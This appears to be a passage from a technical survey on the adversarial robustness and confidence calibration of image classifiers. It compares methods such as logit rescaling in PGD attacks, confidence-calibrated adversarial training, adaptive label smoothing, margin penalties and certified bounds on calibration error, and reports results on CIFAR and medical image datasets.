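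Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with this method, multiplying its logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. The comparison includes friendly adversarial training, which trains on the mildest perturbations that still cause a clear error. The unscaled results come from the original papers:

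| Training | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| Geometry-aware | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Rescaling made the attack weaker on the first two networks and about 10 points stronger on the geometry-aware one. That network had appeared to be the most robust of the three, but was now less robust than the one trained with norm-bounded attacks. A longer attack with five restarts gave a similar drop, from 50.32% to 43.27%. Using 200 PGD steps without rescaling made little difference, so adding steps would not have exposed the problem.

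Hitaj and colleagues cite Croce and Hein's experiment on the network by Atzmon and colleagues in support, but Croce and Hein divided the logits, whereas Hitaj and colleagues multiplied them. Multiplication should help an attack when the logits are too small, as in the example with ten classes, and hinder it when they are too large. Their result therefore suggests that the logits were too small for the attack, not that the model was overconfident. The weighting could produce such logits, because examples far from the boundary contribute little to the loss, so training does little to increase their logit margins. Hitaj and colleagues did not measure confidence or run AutoAttack, so this explanation is a guess.

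### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run into these problems. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that PGD with cross-entropy often overestimates robustness, and proposes rescaling the logits during the attack to reduce floating-point errors. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks that read marks on ballots. These networks often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. The standard DLR loss needs a third class, so the paper used a modified version, which overcame the zero gradients.

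Comparing attacks that use cross-entropy with attacks that use the DLR loss remains a useful check on new defences. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), a defence that masks parts of the input strongly resisted standard gradient attacks, but its robust accuracy was near zero under PGD with the DLR loss. Adding a penalty on the logits and a term that encourages consistent outputs restored much of the robustness to DLR but reduced robustness to the cross-entropy attacks.

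*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this effect deliberately as a defence against attackers who see only the output probabilities. It multiplies the logits by a new random positive number for every query, which disrupts attacks that compare scores between queries, such as Square Attack. In principle, an attacker who sees all the probabilities to enough decimal places can cancel this factor when there are at least three classes. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and the DLR loss is a ratio of such differences, so the factor drops out.

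## Ways to correct the confidence of robust models

Temperature scaling changes a network's confidence but not its predictions. It is the only remedy discussed here with results on margin-trained networks. Croce and colleagues used it to close most of the calibration gap between robust and ordinary networks on clean images. The other methods change the training or guarantee something about the outputs under attack. They were tested on ordinary networks or on networks trained with norm-bounded adversarial training, so it is not known how well they would work on margin-trained ones.

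### One temperature for clean and attacked images

A temperature that suits unaltered inputs can be wrong for attacked ones. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the norm-bounded model was calibrated on attacked inputs but underconfident on unaltered ones. The best temperature for unaltered inputs, 2/3, raises the model's slope from 2 to 3, which matches the ordinary model. The corrected model is therefore overconfident by about 0.05 on attacked inputs. Choosing a separate temperature for each input wouldn't help, because an attacked input at x = 1 is identical to an unaltered one at x = 1.

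A margin-trained network that is overconfident on clean images needs a temperature above 1, which also lowers its confidence on attacked images. Both changes are in the right direction, but the reduction can be much too small for attacked images. Even after a perfect correction on clean images, the mean confidence of the l-infinity MMA network would have to fall by 43 points under AutoAttack to match its accuracy.

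An attacker can also change the confidence and leave every prediction as it was. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tried four attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The table gives the ECE of an 18-layer network after ordinary and after adversarial training, using bins with equal numbers of predictions:

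| Aim of the attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| Raise confidence in the predicted class | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| Lower confidence in the predicted class | 11.9% | 25.6% |
| Raise the true class's probability | 2.5% | 21.8% |
| Lower the true class's probability | 18.8% | 23.5% |

Raising the confidence of the adversarially trained network nearly halves its ECE, so the network must be underconfident, like most of the robust networks Croce and colleagues examined. If it is underconfident in every bin throughout, the first two attacks can raise its mean confidence by 8.8 points or lower it by 4.9. Emde and colleagues did not fit a temperature. This network needs a temperature below 1 on clean images, but that would also magnify the changes an attack makes to the logits.

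Adversarial training still gives some protection. On ImageNet, perturbations of radius 2/255 that lowered the true class's probability raised the ECE of an ordinary 50-layer network from 3.7% to 47.2%, but raised that of an adversarially trained one only from 9.0% to 11.6%.

Corrupted images are difficult for temperature scaling too. Kireev and colleagues, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, used it to lower the ECE of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C from 10.8% to 6.7% after l-infinity training and from 10.5% to 5.8% after l2 training. The remaining errors are large even though Kireev and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising the ECE directly.

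*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) chooses a temperature for each input. For a 50-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images, this gave an ECE of 1.13%, compared with 1.41% for a single temperature and 3.75% without temperature scaling. The difference between adaptive temperatures and a single temperature is smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage was more consistent on corrupted images, where adaptive temperatures gave a lower calibration error at every severity of motion blur. However, an attacker could target the rule that assigns the temperatures.

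### Low confidence on perturbed images

Ordinary norm-bounded training gives each perturbed image the full label of the original. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead teach the network to become uncertain as an adversarial perturbation grows, so that a user can reject predictions with low confidence. For K classes, the target probabilities are

target = λ · (label of the original image) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

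λ = (1 − ‖δ‖ / ε)^10

Here ‖δ‖ is the l-infinity size of the perturbation, which is at most the radius ε. With ten classes, the target probability of the true class falls quickly, from 1 at the image itself to 0.41 at a tenth of the radius and 0.15 at a quarter. From half the radius onwards, the target is practically uniform.

Half of each training batch is clean images with ordinary labels, and the other half is perturbed images with softened labels. Unlike the usual search for perturbations, this one maximises the highest probability of any wrong class, because a low-confidence error does no harm if the user rejects it.

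This method, known as CCAT, limits the logit gaps at perturbed images by changing their labels. At a tenth of the radius, the optimal gap between the true class and any other is 1.85, and at the edge of the ball it is zero. Nothing limits the gap at the clean image. The training therefore favours a steep fall in the logit margin around each image, the opposite of what effective margin regularisation aims for. It also does not directly encourage the input margin to grow, because when all classes have almost the same probability, any of them can be slightly more probable than the rest.

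Stutz and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two points, 0 and ε, that belong to different classes. Each point lies in the ball around the other, so norm-bounded training can assign both labels to the same input. If 70% of the examples are at 0, the best classifier under norm-bounded training misclassifies the remaining 30%. With CCAT, a perturbed example that lands on the other point has a uniform label, which favours neither class, so the clean examples there determine the prediction and the error is zero.

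Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. The table gives the error rate on CIFAR-10 among predictions above the threshold. All the robust networks were trained on l-infinity perturbations with a radius of 0.03. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l0 norm is the number of changed pixels.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity, 0.03 | l-infinity, 0.06 | l2, 2 | l1, 24 | l0, 10 |
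|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Norm-bounded | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 72.3% |
| CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| TRADES | 13.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 96.9% | 36.9% |

CCAT does worse than norm-bounded training on the perturbations used in training, but much better on the other three norms and on clean images. TRADES has the lowest error under both l-infinity attacks, though its network has about ten times as many parameters as the CCAT network.

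The errors under attack are lower bounds, and probably loose ones for CCAT. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the most successful single attack run caused an error of 23.6% in the CCAT network. Taking the worst result for each image over all 84 runs raised this to 39.1%. For a norm-bounded network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Different runs caused different failures in the CCAT network, so further attacks would probably cause more.

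CCAT does not necessarily improve calibration on clean images. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured an ECE of 2.37% for CCAT on CIFAR-10 and 2.49% for an ordinary network of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, CCAT's ECE was higher, at 7.95% compared with 6.11%. However, CCAT avoids the ECE of around 20% that is common after norm-bounded adversarial training.

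*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that the softened labels control the probability of the true class during training, whereas the user sees the highest probability of any class. The two differ whenever the network is wrong, which is when rejecting its prediction matters most. The paper proposes training an additional output to estimate the true class's probability.

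### Weaker perturbations

In *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) use "calibrated" to describe the perturbations and do not report ECE. They argue that some perturbations within the usual radius change what an image shows, so its original label becomes wrong and the model is trained on that wrong label.

To reduce the problem, a second network produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and training multiplies the perturbation δ by this mask. Two terms train the mask network. One keeps the classifier's output close to its output on the full perturbation, and the other lowers the cross-entropy with the original label. The classifier itself minimises

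(1 − p(y)) · L(p(x), y) + β · D( p(x + M·δ), p(x) )

The second term resembles the one in TRADES. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the method reached 84.1% clean accuracy and 54.9% under 100-step PGD, compared with 83.0% and 51.9% for norm-bounded training. But under an attack on the logit margin, the two were almost equal, at 50.8% and 50.9%, so most of the apparent gain in robustness depends on which loss the attack uses. A version that used the logit margin to find its training perturbations kept a small lead, at 51.3%, and a larger network trained this way led by 1.8 points. Huang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

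The mask weakens perturbations, so it may reduce the input margin that training enforces in some directions. Any direct effect on clean-image confidence would come from the factor 1 − p(y), which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Suppose there are two classes and inputs of a certain kind belong to the first class 90% of the time. The first term alone is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of about 0.77, so it favours underconfidence. If the inputs always belong to one class, the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, and the factor does not limit the logits. The factor could help an overconfident margin-trained network that still makes training errors, but it would make a typical norm-bounded network worse.

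### Softer labels near the decision boundary

Qin and colleagues began by observing that calibration varies with the input margin. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they estimated the margin of each test image with an l2 attack and divided the images by margin into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence both rose with the margin, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The ECE was generally largest for images near the decision boundary and close to zero for those farthest away. The exception was the ImageNet group with the smallest margins, which was relatively well calibrated.

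Part of this pattern follows from the accuracies, because overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, which is lowest far from the boundary. The finding also compares images within one network, so it does not imply that a network with larger margins is better calibrated.

Their remedy, AR-AdaLS, softens the training labels by a different amount for each margin group. Label smoothing normally takes a fixed share of the probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. AR-AdaLS adjusts this share after every pass through the training data:

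new target for the true class = old target − α · (confidence − accuracy)

The confidence and accuracy come from held-out images with similar margins, and α is a step size. For example, with an α of 0.1, a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80 would lower a group's target by 0.015. The target starts at 1 and can't go above it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-100, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
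| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Fixed label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64% | 2.27% |

These results are for WideResNet-28-10 networks. A smaller network benefited more on CIFAR-10-C, where AR-AdaLS lowered the average ECE from 16.7% to 6.4%. Fixed label smoothing lowered it to 10.1%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks did about as well as AR-AdaLS, at 6.5%, but has to run all five for each prediction. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AR-AdaLS had an ECE of 13.2%, slightly below the 14.0% of temperature scaling.

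AR-AdaLS softens the labels, which limits the scale of the logits because the loss is then lowest at a finite logit gap. This could suit an overconfident margin-trained network, provided that the softer labels don't interfere with its margin objective. It would do little for an underconfident norm-bounded network, because the rule corrects underconfidence by raising the targets, which are already at their maximum of 1.

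### A minimum gap between logits

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds a target for the logit margin to the training loss. The method, called MaCS, minimises

L(p(x), y) + 0.1 · max(0, 1 − m(x))² + 0.5 · D( p(x), p(x̃) )

where x̃ is a copy of the image with mild noise and blur. The last term has the same form as those in TRADES and CalMO, but it uses no adversarial search.

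The target of 1 is a minimum, because the penalty is zero once the logit margin m(x) exceeds 1, and the cross-entropy can continue to increase the margin. With ten classes, a logit margin of 1 gives the true class a probability between 0.23 and 0.73, so the penalty reaches zero well before the network is very confident.

The penalty can still discourage large logits if the network makes confident training errors. For an image with a logit margin of −4, making all logits 1% larger raises the weighted penalty by about 0.04, roughly as much as it raises the cross-entropy. If the network classifies every training image with a margin above 1, the penalty no longer has this effect, but the consistency term still can where noise or blur changes the output.

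With a 50-layer network, MaCS lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 9.10% to 2.48%. The following table gives the results for CIFAR-100 before and after temperature scaling:

| Training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.57% | 3.42% |
| Label smoothing | 3.14% | 2.89% |
| Mixup | 7.52% | 2.95% |
| MaCS | 3.13% | 2.68% |

Temperature scaling shrinks the advantage of MaCS over cross-entropy from 21.4 points to 0.7, so most of the improvement comes from changing the overall level of confidence. On a different architecture, the margin penalty in MaCS lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 19.3% to 16.5% on its own, the consistency term alone lowered it to 14.3%, and the two together lowered it to 12.6%. Enforcing a minimum logit margin therefore did not cause overconfidence in this test, but Khazem did not attack the networks or try to enlarge their input margins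 directly.

Khazem also reports that MaCS increased the average logit margin by 58% and the size of the logits by only 5%, which would mean that the classes became better separated without much rescaling. The supporting figures are doubtful because the paper gives identical average margins, 2.31 and 3.64, for a 50-layer residual network and for ConvNeXt-Tiny, two very different architectures.

### Prediction sets under attack

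Conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of a single answer, normally sets its threshold on clean images. An attack can therefore make the sets miss the true class more often than intended. Qian and Xing study what happens when the user also attacks the held-out images that determine the threshold.

In the Gaussian example with a slope of 2, the classifier assigns the true class a probability above 0.61 for 90% of unaltered inputs. With 0.61 as the threshold, the set contains the true class only 78% of the time if an attacker moves every input by 0.5 towards the boundary. Setting the threshold on attacked inputs lowers it to 0.36. The set then contains the true class for 90% of attacked inputs and 96% of unaltered ones, but it includes both classes more often. A slope of 3 would change the thresholds but not these frequencies, so a wrong temperature does no harm when there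 are two classes.

The standard guarantee applies when the attacks on the held-out images match those on the test images in kind and strength. The two sets of images must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds on average over many images, so it may not hold for a particular class or kind of image.

A defender rarely knows how strong an attack will be, so Qian and Xing derive a range of test attack strengths for which the frequency stays close to the target, such as between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%. Strengthening the attack on the held-out images shifts this range towards stronger test attacks but does not widen it. The range is wider for networks with flat outputs, where the true class's probability changes more slowly with the input. The range is approximate because the derivation assumes smooth probabilities and small attacks and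 drops higher-order terms.

### Bounds on calibration error

Emde and colleagues seek a guarantee on the confidence itself. They use randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's outputs. This gives an l2 radius within which the predicted class cannot change, and lower and upper limits on the confidence. These guarantees hold with high probability.

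These limits give an exact worst case for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right prediction or 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an attacker can move the confidence of two predictions, one right and one wrong, anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case is a confidence of 0.4 in the right prediction and 0.6 in the wrong one, which gives a Brier score of 0.36.

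The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound because errors can cancel within a bin. For example, if two predictions with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6 share a bin and one is correct, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. If both confidences are 0.6, the ECE is 0.1. Emde and colleagues therefore search over the confidences and their assignment to bins together. The search may miss the worst case, so they call the result an approximate certificate. It covers only images whose predicted class they can certify at the chosen radius.

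They also fine-tuned smoothed networks on perturbations that maximise the calibration error or the Brier score. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the approximate worst-case ECE from 49.3% to, at best, 41.3% at an l2 radius of 0.5, and from 56.4% to 47.1% at a radius of 1. Improvements were slight at small radii and only 1 to 2% on ImageNet. Even after this training, the bounds allow very poor calibration.

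Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound that requires neither smoothing nor retraining. For each confidence bin, it is the sum of three terms:

gap between accuracy and confidence under attack ≤ gap on clean images + sampling error + L·R

R is the l2 radius of the attack, and L is the steepest slope of the confidence among the images in the bin. For a bin with 100 images, a clean gap of 0.05, an L of 0.2 and an R of 0.1, the sampling term is 0.136 and L·R is 0.02, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.02 = 0.206. The sampling term is the largest and would fall to 0.043 with 1,000 images. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is at least L·R away from both edges of the bin, so that the attack cannot move them into another bin.

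This is a guarantee only under strong assumptions. Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient at each unaltered image, and the confidence may change faster elsewhere in the ball. The sampling term also does not account for accuracy lost to the attack. If the estimate of L is valid, this omission does not matter for images whose confidence stays above 0.5, because the predicted class cannot change unless the confidence first falls to 0.5 or below. In lower-confidence bins, many predictions could change while the confidence hardly moves.

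The bound was tested on 11 medical image datasets with five kinds of perturbation and a radius of 0.1. For transformer networks, it held in 90 to 99% of the bins when the test images resembled the held-out ones. For an 18-layer residual network, it held in 95 to 99% of the bins on such images, but in only 23 to 57% when the test images came from a different distribution. The method needs only labelled images and the network's gradients, so it could be applied to the released MMA networks without retraining them.
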